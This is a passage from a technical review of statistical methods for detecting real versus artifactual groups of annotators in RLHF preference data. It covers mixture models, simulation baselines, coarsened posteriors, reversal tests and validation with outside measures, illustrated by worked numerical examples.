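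The best score was only 0.199, and the clusters matched the programmed groups moderately well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443. The sexism-detection clusters described earlier scored 0.43 without showing clear groups, though scores based on such different features aren't strictly comparable. Training a separate reward model for each cluster raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%, but the single model was an unusually weak baseline, since random guessing would be right half the time.

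*Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* models each person's ranking as a noisy copy of their cluster's consensus ranking and uses a Dirichlet process to infer the number of clusters, which can be one. In the simulations, 100 people in three groups ranked 30 items. The second group's consensus was the exact reverse of the first's, and the third group's swapped the top and bottom halves. The model found three clusters in 93% of datasets that recorded people's top choices and 87% of those that recorded pairwise comparisons. An ordinary mixture model, with the number of clusters read off a plot, found three in 57% and 33%, respectively.

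These are good results, but the groups were very different, and the simulated rankings came from the same kind of model that the researchers fitted, so the within-class model was guaranteed to be correct. Every simulated population also contained at least two groups, as in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments, so none of these studies shows how often a method splits a single group.

### Classes of comparisons instead of people

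Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use a mixture whose class shares depend on the prompt:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\big).$$

The formula has no term for the annotator. Each comparison has its own latent class, so the same person can belong to one class for one prompt and another for the next. The researchers choose $K$ themselves and report that accuracy stays fairly stable as $K$ increases, so accuracy doesn't point to a particular number of groups.

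The training data make it even harder to interpret the classes as groups of people. One dataset, HelpSteer2, has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings on each quality into comparisons, removed pairs in which the same response won on every quality, and mixed the rest. If response $A$ is more correct and response $B$ is more verbose, $A$ wins one comparison in the data and $B$ wins another. A single annotator who rated both qualities could have produced this apparent disagreement.

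The training method also penalises unequal class shares, to stop one class from dominating. This penalty would tend to spread the fitted shares across several classes even if one were enough, so the spread can't be evidence that several are needed.

Shen and colleagues tested the classes on qualities such as humour and scientific rigour. When they took the best class for each quality, average accuracy on one benchmark was 92%, far above that of a single reward model. However, picking the best of several classes by their test scores favours the mixture. For a harder test, they trained the models on preference-700K, a large pool of comparisons from several sources. On the same benchmark, the single model scored 80%, an ordinary mixture with fixed shares 79%, and MiCRo 81% after extra training on examples that stated what the user wanted. The ordinary mixture, the closest of these to MaxMin-RLHF,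 did slightly worse than the single model, which has no groups.

MiCRo may still be useful for personalisation, since users want different qualities at different times. Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has irreducible error when preferences come from a mixture of different groups, but the proof assumes that these groups exist.

### Groups among real annotators

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) cluster real annotators by how often they agree. Their 40 datasets contain sentiment, emotion and hate-speech labels for texts in 18 languages. They measure each pair's agreement on the texts both annotators labelled, convert it into a distance, and then run k-means on the distances. They set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators for any text, preferring odd numbers to avoid ties in voting across clusters. With three annotators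 per text, the method therefore gives three clusters regardless of the annotators' views, and if the same three people labelled every text, each person is a cluster.

In the 15 datasets with enough annotators to group, models trained on clusters usually predicted the majority label better than models trained on majority votes or on individual annotators. Some of the largest gains are poor evidence for the clusters, because the majority-vote model scored about the same as always predicting a single label would. For sentiment in Mozambican Portuguese, the best cluster method scored 66.3 on macro-F1, which averages performance across the labels, and the majority-vote model scored 26.5. About 66% of the texts are neutral, and always predicting "neutral" would also score 26.5. In Nigerian Pidgin, the majority-vote model scored 23.5, and always predicting "negative" would score about 23.7.

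Grouping also gives each model more training data than an individual annotator can supply. Belay and colleagues give this as one reason for their gains, noting that one Nigerian Pidgin annotator supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676. Random groups of the same size would share this advantage, so they would be a fairer comparison. Scoring against the majority label is also a problem for a method meant to preserve minority views, because a cluster that accurately expresses such a view will often disagree with that label.

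A smaller study, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used comparisons of Reddit post summaries. It learned a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 workers and used the lists to split the workers into two groups. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, while the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are close to guessing, and a fair comparison would need the single model's accuracy on each group separately. The lists may also contain little information about the workers. The highest similarity the paper mentions between two workers is 0.45, but if the lists were random, about seven of the 210 pairs would be at least that similar.

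The nonparametric ranking model gives somewhat better evidence, because it could have returned a single cluster. For the film ratings mentioned in the first section, from 206 people on 50 films, it assigned a probability of about 98% to two clusters. As with other mixtures, the two clusters might only approximate a continuous range of tastes. The researchers had also selected the films whose ratings varied most, which probably made differences between people easier to find.

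### Several orderings from one respondent

The most common argument for annotator groups is that modelling them improves prediction of held-out answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found this improvement even though they analysed each language model separately. They asked seven models to compare every pair of items within four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry mixture with up to five components to each model's answers, using a Dirichlet process prior to favour fewer components.

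Five-fold cross-validation divided the pairs of items into five parts and predicted each part with a mixture fitted to the other four. The mixture did at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, and its gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

Half-lives have one correct order, so different values can't explain these components. Chawla and colleagues attribute them to "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items. In the city comparisons for DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, two components with a combined weight of 41% ranked Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third by population and almost level with New York, while the largest component ranked it 41st. The mixture used extra orderings to represent the model's inconsistency about Denver.

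Chawla and colleagues interpret the components differently for moral questions, suggesting that a language model contains several perspectives learned from many authors. They may be right, but the same statistical result appears on factual questions, so the result can't establish this interpretation. They acknowledge that their components lack independent validation and that correlated errors could look like several orderings. The method doesn't always find several components. It needed only one for Gemma 4 31B on cities, half-lives and moral dilemmas.

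Cross-validation protects against fitting random noise, because noise in one part of the data doesn't help to predict another, but it doesn't protect against a systematic error in the within-class model. Annotators' differences in strictness and consistency persist from one answer to the next, as do their mistakes about Denver. A mixture that captures any of these will predict new answers better than a single simple model, even if its classes match no groups of people.

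A fairer test would compare the mixture with a richer model that has no groups. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe one possible model in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They calculated the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in 550,000 comparisons, and found the main directions in which these differences varied. Each direction acts as a reward function, and a user's preferences are a weighted combination of these functions.

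This method uses no record of who answered, yet it finds specialised rewards much like those from a mixture model. With a small reward model, the best direction for humour predicted 96% of choices, compared with 69% for the trained single reward. The comparison favours the direction, because Luo and colleagues picked it from 100 by its test score. But it shows that a continuous model can produce specialised rewards, as a model with groups can.

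### One shared reward that looks like two groups

Suppose all annotators want an AI system to give detailed answers to coding questions and brief answers to personal ones. In each case, the reward for the better style is 2 higher, so people choose it 88% of the time. Half the annotators mostly ask about code and the other half mostly ask about their lives. Everyone makes 20 comparisons between a detailed and a brief answer, 18 on their usual topic and 2 on the other.

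An analyst uses a reward with the same weight for detail on every prompt. With a single class, the best weight is zero, because detailed answers win half of all comparisons. With two classes, the analyst finds that one group chooses detailed answers 80% of the time and the other chooses brief answers 80% of the time. The table shows how well each model performs on this population.

| Model | New choices predicted correctly | Gain in fit per annotator |
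|---|---|---|
| One class, one weight for detail | 50% | – |
| Two classes, each with its own weight | 80% | 3.3 nats |
| One class, with a separate weight for each topic | 88% | 6.6 nats |

The second class adds only two parameters, so BIC would favour it with just a few annotators. The classes would also pass several informal checks. They have opposite preferences, which differences in consistency can't produce. People who keep the same interests would be assigned to the same class next month, and a new sample of annotators would split in the same way. Class membership would also correlate with people's backgrounds, because the first class would contain more programmers. But if everyone answered the same prompts, the disagreement would disappear.

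This example requires a reward model in which the preferred style can't depend on the topic. Gopinadh and colleagues use such a model, a logistic regression that adds a term for the prompt to a term for the difference between the responses. The preference for detail it estimates is therefore the same for every prompt. This did no harm in their study because their simulated raters had fixed tastes, but it could create false groups in real data.

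Most reward models are language models that process the prompt and response together, so they can learn that good style depends on the topic. An algorithm that clusters annotators with these models might still group them by topic when training data are limited. Suppose one of two reward models is trained on more coding prompts at first, by chance. It will become better at predicting choices about code, so the algorithm will assign more programmers to it, which gives it still more coding prompts. Researchers could check for this plausible risk by comparing the prompts in each cluster.

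### How often two annotators judge the same thing

Prompts shared by several annotators would help separate differences between people from differences between topics, but many feedback datasets have few. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, participants held 8,011 conversations, or about five each. According to Zhang and colleagues, PRISM and the widely used HH dataset both have one annotator per prompt.

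*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) lists the numbers of raters and items in eight safety datasets. The last column of this table gives the average number of items two raters have in common, estimated from those counts.

| Dataset | Raters | Items | Raters per item | Items two raters share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (chatbot conversations) | 1,300 | 7,500 | 1 | 0 |
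| D3 (offensive language) | 4,300 | 4,600 | 30 | 0.2 |
| DIVE (generated images) | 636 | 1,000 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Severity (harmful topics) | 1,400 | 66 | 742 | 19 |
| DICES-990 (chatbot conversations) | 119 | 990 | 52 | 190 |

Having many raters per item doesn't guarantee that any two raters share many items. D3 has 30 raters per item, but most pairs of raters have no items in common, so an analyst couldn't cluster raters by agreement without imputing most of the distances between them. DICES-990 is much better suited to this kind of clustering because two raters typically share enough items to show whether they disagree about particular conversations or just differ in strictness.

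In PRISM, nobody's judgments can be compared directly with anyone else's. A mixture model can still assign these people to classes, because its reward functions predict how someone who asked about politics would have judged an answer about cooking. The groups then depend on how well predictions from one topic hold for another, and in the example of code and personal questions they do not hold.

Community Alignment deliberately includes some shared prompts. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that users received a pre-written opening prompt about 2% of the time and otherwise chose their own topics. Zhang and colleagues count 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which would account for at least 11% of the comparisons. The two figures therefore probably measure different things. The shared prompts are the best place to look for groups, since differences in topic can't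 explain disagreements about the same prompt.

### Groups that match independently measured values

Saakyan and colleagues start with groups that other researchers had already defined. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and other subjects, and political scientists have used it to place countries in cultural zones. Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters to these zones, mainly by country of birth or longest residence, and tested whether the zones helped to predict safety ratings. Their basic model for ratings on a scale is

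$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $H_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s rating of item $j$, $u_i$ is the rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings, $v_j$ is the item's general level and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is an error. This is a proper one-group alternative, because it already allows lasting differences between individuals. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved it in most datasets. Cultural zones improved the predictions further in six datasets.

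This evidence avoids two weaknesses of the clustering studies, because the groups were defined without using the ratings and the result recurs in data that different teams collected for different purposes. The evidence from PRISM is weaker because people from different zones may have had different conversations, but in several of the other datasets raters from different countries judged the same items.

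The differences are modest, however. Zones explained about 5% of the variance between raters on average. Two equally large groups that differed this much would have means less than half a standard deviation apart, and their distributions would overlap by about 82%. The combined distribution would have a single peak. A researcher who clustered the ratings without knowing the zones would probably not find them, so a mixture model can miss real groups whose average values differ.

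The model also adds the same amount to all of a zone's ratings, so it mainly shows that raters in some zones are stricter than those in others. Saakyan and colleagues separately estimate that about 10% of items are likely to be labelled safe when cultural groups are not adequately represented among annotators, even though at least one group considers them unsafe. General differences in strictness could produce many such cases, because raters in stricter zones would label borderline items unsafe when others would not. Strictness may reflect values, but these results aren't yet evidence that the zones rank harms differently.

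Human answers to the moral dilemmas in the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should spare, offer more direct signs of opposed values. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture model to these answers. In the largest component, with 59% of comparisons, the answers favored sparing children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they favored sparing doctors, executives and other law-abiding or high-status people over these groups. These opposite priorities are both easy to understand. But like MiCRo, the model assigns classes to comparisons instead of people, so it can't show whether 26% of people hold the second view or many people sometimes answer that way.

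PRISM contains material for a better check of individual values. *PRISM-X* reports that, before seeing any responses, participants wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI system should behave and a statement of their own values. Clusters of ratings would be much more convincing if they matched these statements among people who had discussed similar topics. A failure to match would be harder to interpret, because people with opposed values can't reveal them by choosing between answers that take the same side. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods struggled to learn value differences from PRISM because the 21 language models had given such similar responses.

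## How can a researcher test whether a detected group is real?

Detected groups can be false for several reasons, and no single test covers all of them. Researchers can instead run six checks in order. Each has a null hypothesis:

| Step | Null hypothesis | What passing the step rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enrich the within-class model | One class is enough once its members can differ by degree | Classes that only repair an oversimplified model of the individual |
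| 2. Simulate a population with no groups | The clustering method finds equally distinct groups there | Groups that the method produces by itself |
| 3. Refit on growing subsamples | The number of groups is the same at every sample size | Classes that multiply as data accumulate |
| 4. Look for reversed preferences | Everyone prefers the same option in each comparison, more or less strongly | Differences in consistency alone |
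| 5. Predict new answers, recruit new people | Groups predict no better than the best one-class model | Groups fitted to noise |
| 6. Compare with outside measures | Groups add nothing to what individual scores already explain | Groups that exist only in the answers that defined them |

A group passes step 3 if the data are consistent with the null hypothesis, and passes the other steps if the data contradict that hypothesis.

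### The data to collect

At a minimum, a researcher needs a record of who gave each answer. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts groups from pooled comparisons alone, and one of its examples shows the danger of working without that record. Option 1 beats every other option 90% of the time, options 2 and 3 each beat option 4 90% of the time, and options 2 and 3 tie. The method fits three groups to these figures, one of which contains 10% of people and ranks the options in the reverse order of the largest group.

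A single population would produce the same figures if everybody ranked option 1 first and option 4 last, had no preference between 2 and 3, and picked the wrong option 10% of the time. A researcher can distinguish the two explanations by checking each person's answers. If the reversed group exists, 10% of people will go against the majority in all five comparisons other than 2 versus 3, compared with about one in 100,000 if people only make occasional mistakes.

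Several annotators need to judge the same items, and some need to judge the same item again in a later session. Developers should randomise which response appears on the left and record the order, because some annotators habitually click one side. Annotators should also have the option to express no preference. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) gave this option to listeners who compared two versions of a recording, and separately analysed how often they expressed a preference and which version they preferred. The paper notes that offering this option departs from an international standard for such tests and that researchers still debate its effects.

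For step 6, people should complete outside measures, such as a written statement of values, before they see any responses. Finally, analysts should set aside some annotators and some items before clustering.

### Step 1: enrich the within-class model

The analyst first fits a model with a single class whose members can differ in consistency, strictness and any other trait that varies by degree. When the data are labels, the model should also let texts differ in how sharply they separate people. The analyst then adds a second class and checks whether it is still needed.

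Gollini and Murphy (2013), in *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data*, describe a hybrid of this kind for yes-or-no answers. A person in class $g$ answers "yes" to question $m$ with probability

$$P(x_m = 1 \mid y, g) = \sigma(b_{mg} + w_{mg}\,y),$$

where $y$ is the person's position on a continuous trait, $b_{mg}$ is how readily the class says yes to that question, and $w_{mg}$ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Setting every $w_{mg}$ to zero gives an ordinary latent class model, and using one class gives a purely continuous model. Gollini and Murphy applied the hybrid to a survey of 21,574 people about long-term care and to votes in the US Congress. In both cases it fitted much better than either simpler model and still found several classes, so a continuous trait doesn't always make groups disappear.

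For comparisons, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, provide a detailed model with no groups at all. Annotator $u$'s answer to a comparison of $i$ with $j$ is

$$y_{uij} = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + (\delta_{ui} - \delta_{uj}) + \gamma_u + \varepsilon_{uij},$$

where $\theta$ is a ranking that everyone shares, $\delta_u$ is the annotator's personal departure from it, $\gamma_u$ is a habit of clicking one side, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The model assumes that most people have no personal departure and no such habit. The fitting algorithm starts from the shared ranking and lets individuals depart from it one after another, typically beginning with the most unusual. The analyst has to decide when to stop, because the full model would overfit.

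Passing this step is strong evidence only if the one-class model was rich enough. Real groups can also fail it, because a rich model can treat their differences as individual variation. For example, Xu and colleagues' model could describe a community of 30 people with shared values as 30 unrelated individuals, so an analyst should check whether the personal departures resemble each other.

Hybrids also have many parameters. With 50 questions and one trait, a second class in Gollini and Murphy's model adds 101 parameters. With 300 annotators, a researcher using BIC would accept the second class only if it improved the fit by more than 0.96 nats per person. Giving both classes the same $w_m$ for each question halves the required improvement to 0.48 nats, which makes real groups easier to find.

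In *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, Wallin and Huang (2026) built a hybrid model for ratings with ordered categories. Each class has its own distribution of the trait and can also respond differently to particular questions. They show that researchers can't separate these two kinds of difference using the data without a further assumption. A model in which a class is stricter in general can have exactly the same likelihood as one in which the class has average strictness but reacts more strongly to every text.

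Wallin and Huang penalise differences on individual questions, so that the model prefers an explanation in which most questions work the same way for everyone. The analyst must choose the size of the penalty. The method works well if two communities disagree about three texts out of 50. Communities with different values might disagree about most of the texts, and Wallin and Huang advise caution in interpreting the results in that case.

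### A worked example

The figures in this example are expected values for two invented populations. Suppose 500 annotators each make five comparisons between a cautious reply and a blunt one. In the "scale" population, people's probabilities of choosing the cautious reply are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so there are no groups. In the "camps" population, half the people choose the cautious reply 85% of the time and the other half choose it 15% of the time.

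The analyst fits models in which all members of a class have the same probability, and models in which the members' probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The table shows how far each model's BIC is above the lowest BIC for that population.

| Model | Parameters | Scale | Camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, identical members | 1 | 364 | 729 |
| Two classes, identical members | 3 | 21 | 0 |
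| Three classes, identical members | 5 | 19 | 12 |
| One class, varying members | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Two classes, varying members | 5 | 19 | 12 |

An analyst who tried only models that treat a group's members as identical would report three groups in the scale population and two in the camps population. If the model lets members vary, the analyst would find one group in the scale population and still two in the camps population. In this example, step 1 gives the right answer for both populations.

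### Step 2: simulate a population with no groups

The analyst generates several hundred simulated datasets from the best one-class model in step 1 and runs the entire clustering procedure on each. The simulated annotators should see the same prompts as the real ones and skip the same questions. If the original analysis converted answers into embeddings, filled in missing distances or chose $K$ by silhouette score, the analyst must repeat those steps on each simulated dataset. The $p$-value is the share of simulated datasets with groups at least as distinct as those in the real data.

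*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) shows why this baseline matters. It estimated that 87.6% of the model-specific preference signal depended on the measuring instrument. In data built to contain no instrument effect, the same statistic reached 36.5% at the 95th percentile. Without that baseline, a researcher could have mistaken a result of 30% for evidence of an instrument effect.

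The baseline used to test for groups has to match the claim being tested. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics, compares the designers' agreement with the agreement expected if five raters ranked four designs at random. The designers agreed more than that, which shows that their rankings contain information. But a single group with a shared taste would also agree more than random raters, so this comparison can't show whether there are several groups.

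In the worked example, nearly every dataset simulated from the one-class model will appear to contain at least two classes if the analyst fits only classes whose members are identical, so finding two classes is not by itself evidence of real groups. A better statistic is the log-likelihood of two classes with identical members minus that of one class with varying members. In the scale population, the expected value is −7, and simulations from the fitted one-class model would average about −7 with a standard deviation of 4. In the camps population, the expected value is +18, but simulations would average about −16 with a standard deviation of 5. The camps value is therefore more than six standard deviations above the average for a population without groups.

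The choice of statistic makes a large difference. If the analyst had used the gain from moving from one class to two, with identical members within each class, the camps would have scored 371 nats. That is only about two standard deviations above the simulated average of 317 (standard deviation 28), even though the camps are real.

Comparing the real data with data simulated from a one-class model is misleading if the model leaves out something important. If annotators see different topics and the model has no term for topic, the simulated data will lack a pattern found in the real data, and the groups will look more distinct than chance would allow. A small $p$-value is therefore evidence only against the one-class model used in the simulation.

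### Step 3: refit on growing subsamples

The analyst draws several random subsets of annotators at each of several sizes, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 people, clusters each subset, and plots the estimated number of groups against subset size. The analyst should sample people rather than individual answers, so that all of each person's answers stay together.

This step follows from Cai and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, because an estimate can look stable at any one sample size and still rise at a larger one.

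In the scale population, BIC with identical members would choose two classes up to about 400 annotators and then stay at three, as with the five borderline texts earlier. A plot that started at 500 annotators would look stable, so the analyst should also vary the number of questions.

A class count that rises with sample size doesn't prove an artifact either, because larger samples also reveal small communities that smaller samples miss. In the camps population, when the model let members of a class vary, BIC would select one class until there were about 220 annotators and would find the two real groups only above that number, so a study of 100 people would have missed them. Examining each new class helps to tell the two cases apart. A new class may be a real community if its members prefer different responses from everyone else, whereas one that splits an existing class into adjacent parts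 is probably compensating for a poor fit between the model's assumed shape and the data.

### Why the usual statistics aren't enough

BIC and the bootstrap likelihood-ratio test can't replace these steps. In the growth-curve simulations described earlier, both usually found two classes in large samples from a single, mildly skewed population.

Researchers also report an entropy index, which measures how confidently the model assigns people to classes:

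$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_k -p_{ik}\ln p_{ik}}{n \ln K},$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to class $k$. A value of 1 means that every assignment is certain. With two classes of identical members, the index would be 0.69 in the scale population and 0.88 in the camps population, which seems informative.

But the index also depends on how many comparisons each person makes. If people in the scale population made 50 comparisons instead of five, the index would rise to about 0.96. The model would assign almost everyone to one half of the scale or the other with near certainty, even though there would still be no gap between the halves. High entropy values therefore show that the analyst has plenty of data on each person.

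### Methods that tolerate a slightly wrong model

Some statisticians have tried to change the inference so that small errors in the within-class model don't create new classes. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a "coarsened" posterior. It assumes only that the model generated data close to those observed, at an uncertain distance, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference assumes that the model generated exactly the observed data.

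When the distance is relative entropy and has an exponential prior with mean $1/\alpha$, the method amounts approximately to raising the likelihood to a power:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}^{\,\zeta_n}, \qquad \zeta_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}.$$

In effect, this reduces the sample size from $n$ to $n\zeta_n$, which never exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$, a sample of 100 counts as 50 and a sample of 10,000 counts as 99. The evidence for an extra class can't keep growing with the sample size, so it no longer outweighs the penalty.

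They illustrate the idea with a coin. Suppose the coin is fair, but recording errors make it appear to land heads 51% of the time. With enough tosses, an ordinary analysis will assign a probability close to 1 to the coin being biased. An analyst willing to tolerate errors of about 2 percentage points would set $\alpha$ to 1,250, and the coarsened analysis would then continue to favour a fair coin however many tosses were recorded. If the coin landed heads 56% of the time, the coarsened analysis would favour bias.

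Miller and Dunson tested the method on mixtures by simulating two skewed groups and fitting normal components. The ordinary posterior shifted toward more components as the sample grew to 10,000. With $\alpha = 100$, the coarsened posterior stabilized at two.

Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. In a dataset of 4,215 galaxy velocities, values between about 100 and 500 gave three or four groups that matched the visible humps in the histogram, while the ordinary posterior split them into many small groups. Analysts of annotator data usually have no such histogram to guide them. Miller and Dunson had no way to estimate $\alpha$ from the data and left this to future work, so it makes sense to report the number of groups over a range of values.

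Coarsening also protects only against small errors. In the scale population, a second class of identical members improves the fit by 0.36 nats per person. With BIC as a rough guide, the coarsened analysis with $\alpha = 100$ would reject the third class but still accept the second, reporting two groups where there are none. The method reduces false groups partly by ignoring small improvements in fit, so it also misses subtle real groups. A real community whose class improved the fit by only 0.005 nats per person would go undetected at any sample size, because the total gain could never exceed half a nat.

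Later work combines coarsening with better within-class models. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020), which clusters very large samples of cells, first allows each cluster to be lopsided and then uses coarsening to absorb the remaining misfit. This order makes sense for annotators too, since coarsening works best when the remaining error is small. According to the paper, the choice of distance also matters because it determines which errors the method tolerates.

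### Step 4: look for reversed preferences

Differences in consistency can't make someone prefer the opposite response, so a reversal is evidence that annotators differ in more than consistency. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives a likelihood-ratio test based on this idea. The null hypothesis is that all annotators lean toward the same response in each comparison, though the strength of their preferences can vary freely.

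Si applied the test to an experiment in which 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to the same chocolate bar, a 3 Musketeers, ten times per snack. The calculation assumes a shared direction for each snack and looks for answers that contradict it. If the shared direction is "yes" and someone says yes only a share $\bar\rho$ of the time, with $\bar\rho$ below one half, the closest probability that the null hypothesis allows is one half. That person adds

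$$20\,\big[\bar\rho\ln(2\bar\rho) + (1-\bar\rho)\ln(2(1-\bar\rho))\big]$$

to the statistic. Three yeses out of ten add 1.6, and no yeses add 13.9. The analyst repeats the calculation for the direction "no", keeps whichever direction gives the smaller total for that snack, and adds up the 17 totals.

The result was 3,363. The exact reference distribution is complicated, so Si used a chi-squared distribution with 527 degrees of freedom, one for each combination of person and snack. This makes the test conservative. The 5% threshold is about 581, so the test firmly rejected the idea that everybody had the same tastes.

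The reported statistic is surprisingly large. At most 15 of 31 people can be in the minority on any snack, so the maximum possible value is about 3,535, and coming so close would require nearly even splits on almost all 17 snacks. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Si also reports the answers for two of the snacks:

| Preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar | Preferred M&M's to the bar | People |
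|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 9 |
| Never | Always | 6 |
| Always | Always | 7 |
| Never | Never | 4 |
| Other answers | | 5 |

These two snacks alone contribute at least 319 to the statistic. A conservative threshold for two snacks would be about 81.

Every question in the table used the same chocolate bar for comparison, so two people who agreed about all the other snacks could give opposite answers just because one of them loved that bar. Annotators similarly compare each text with their own threshold for "harmful", so the test could mistake a difference in strictness for a reversal. To rule this out, an analyst needs to find both people who accept A but not B and people who accept B but not A. The snack data contain nine people of one kind and six of the other, so these tastes really are opposed.

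Opposed tastes still don't imply groups. Among the 26 people with perfectly consistent answers, 16 preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and 13 preferred M&M's. If the two tastes were unrelated, the four rows would contain 8, 5, 8 and 5 people on average, close to the actual 9, 6, 7 and 4. People had strong and stable preferences, but their choices on these two snacks show no sign of a fruit group and a chocolate group.

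The test also assumes that a person's ten answers are independent. Suppose everyone had a 70% chance of preferring a snack when they first saw it, and then repeated their first answer from memory. About nine of the 31 people would say no ten times, and the test would find reversals that didn't exist. Repeats should therefore be far enough apart that people don't answer from memory.

Few annotation projects can pay for ten repeats, but testing classes instead of individuals is cheaper. The analyst first assigns people to classes using half of the items. On the other half, the analyst uses some of the people to find comparisons where the classes seem to prefer opposite responses, then tests those comparisons on the remaining people. If 62 of 100 people in one class and 38 of 100 in the other choose response A, each result is 2.4 standard errors from an even split. Si split the data in a similar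 way in a study of image judgments, to avoid finding and testing a pattern on the same answers. Both classes must have judged the same prompts, or a difference in topics could look like opposite preferences.

Pooled choices are much less informative. In a related task with the same snacks, KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in only 61%. If everybody shared one ranking and chose more consistently when the gap was larger, the last figure would have to be at least 84%. It may be lower because people have opposed tastes or because KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. Si found that 42% of the 680 possible sets of three snacks broke this rule, and that differences in taste could explain every case, but this doesn't show that they did.

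### Step 5: predict new answers and recruit new people

The analyst fits the classes to some of each person's answers and predicts the rest. These predictions should be compared with those of the best one-class model from step 1, because classes almost always predict better than a model in which everyone is identical. For each person, the analyst calculates the difference in log-likelihood between the two models, then finds the average difference and its standard error.

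Another check needs no complicated model. Suppose everyone in the worked example makes a sixth comparison. The table shows the chance of choosing the cautious reply again.

| Cautious choices out of five | Scale | Camps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 75% |
| 4 | 71% | 85% |
| 5 | 86% | 85% |

In the camps population, people who chose the cautious reply four times and people who chose it five times behave alike on the sixth comparison, because nearly all of them belong to the same camp. In the scale population, people with five cautious choices are noticeably more cautious on the sixth comparison than people with four. If members of a supposed group still differ by degree on new questions, the group is probably a slice of a continuous range.

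A researcher can also check whether the same groups appear in new people. The researcher fits the classes separately to two samples, sorts a third sample once with each set of classes, and uses the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the two sortings agree. Low agreement means the groups reflect noise or an unstable algorithm.

High agreement is weaker evidence of real groups than it seems, because a systematic error replicates as reliably as a real community does. In the scale population, two large samples would each produce a class that mostly chose the cautious reply and a class that mostly chose the blunt one. The classes from both samples would sort new people identically, with an index of 1, even though no groups exist.

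### Step 6: compare groups with outside measures

Wallin and Huang describe their classes as response groups whose meaning needs external validation. The outside measure should be one that the claimed values ought to predict, such as a written statement of what an AI system should do, or the settings a person later chooses for their own assistant. Researchers should name the measure and the expected direction before they see the classes. If they test 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one false "significant" difference.

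As the debate over growth models showed, false classes can also differ on outside measures, so a useful test must ask whether the classes add anything to individual scores. The analyst can fit

$$z_i = a + b\,s_i + c\,g_i + e_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the outside measure, $s_i$ is the person's score on the continuous trait, and $g_i$ is 1 for members of one class and 0 for members of the other. The null hypothesis is $c = 0$. In the scale population, if the outside measure rises steadily with people's preference for caution, $c$ will be zero once the number of cautious choices is in the model. In the camps population, the measure will jump between the camps and hardly change within them, so $c$ will not be zero. A curved relationship between the score and the measure can also make $c$ differ from zero, so the analyst should plot the data as well.

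Outside variables can distort the classes a model finds if they are added too early. Liu and Perera (2021), in *Extending Mixture of Experts Model to Investigate Heterogeneity of Trajectories*, distinguish between variables that predict which class people belong to and variables that affect their answers directly. For example, older annotators might miss the insult in a text full of recent slang. Age would then affect their answers to that text directly, whatever their values. If the model allows age to affect only class membership, it might produce a separate class of older people to account for this effect. Liu and Perera cite simulations in which ignoring direct effects had severe consequences. They also cite two simulation studies that recommend choosing the number of classes before adding any outside variables.

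A negative result in this step is hard to interpret. The groups may be false, the outside measure may be too noisy, or it may measure the wrong values. For example, people who disagree about how blunt an AI system should be could easily agree about religion and politics.

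## When does it matter that a group is an artifact?

A group that fails the tests in the previous section may still be useful. Researchers use clusters of annotators to predict individual answers, to summarise how people vary, and to give a group standing in a decision, which means the decision must satisfy the group as a group. Some of these uses depend more than others on whether the group exists.

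### Predicting individual answers

False classes can be harmless when a developer only needs to predict a person's next choice. In the earlier "scale" population, people's chances of choosing a cautious reply over a blunt one ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer has seen five choices from each person and wants to predict the sixth. A model that treats everyone as identical gets 50% right. A model with two false classes, one cautious and one blunt, gets 71% right, and so does the correct model, which has no groups. These two models do equally well because both predict that each person will choose the reply they chose more often before.

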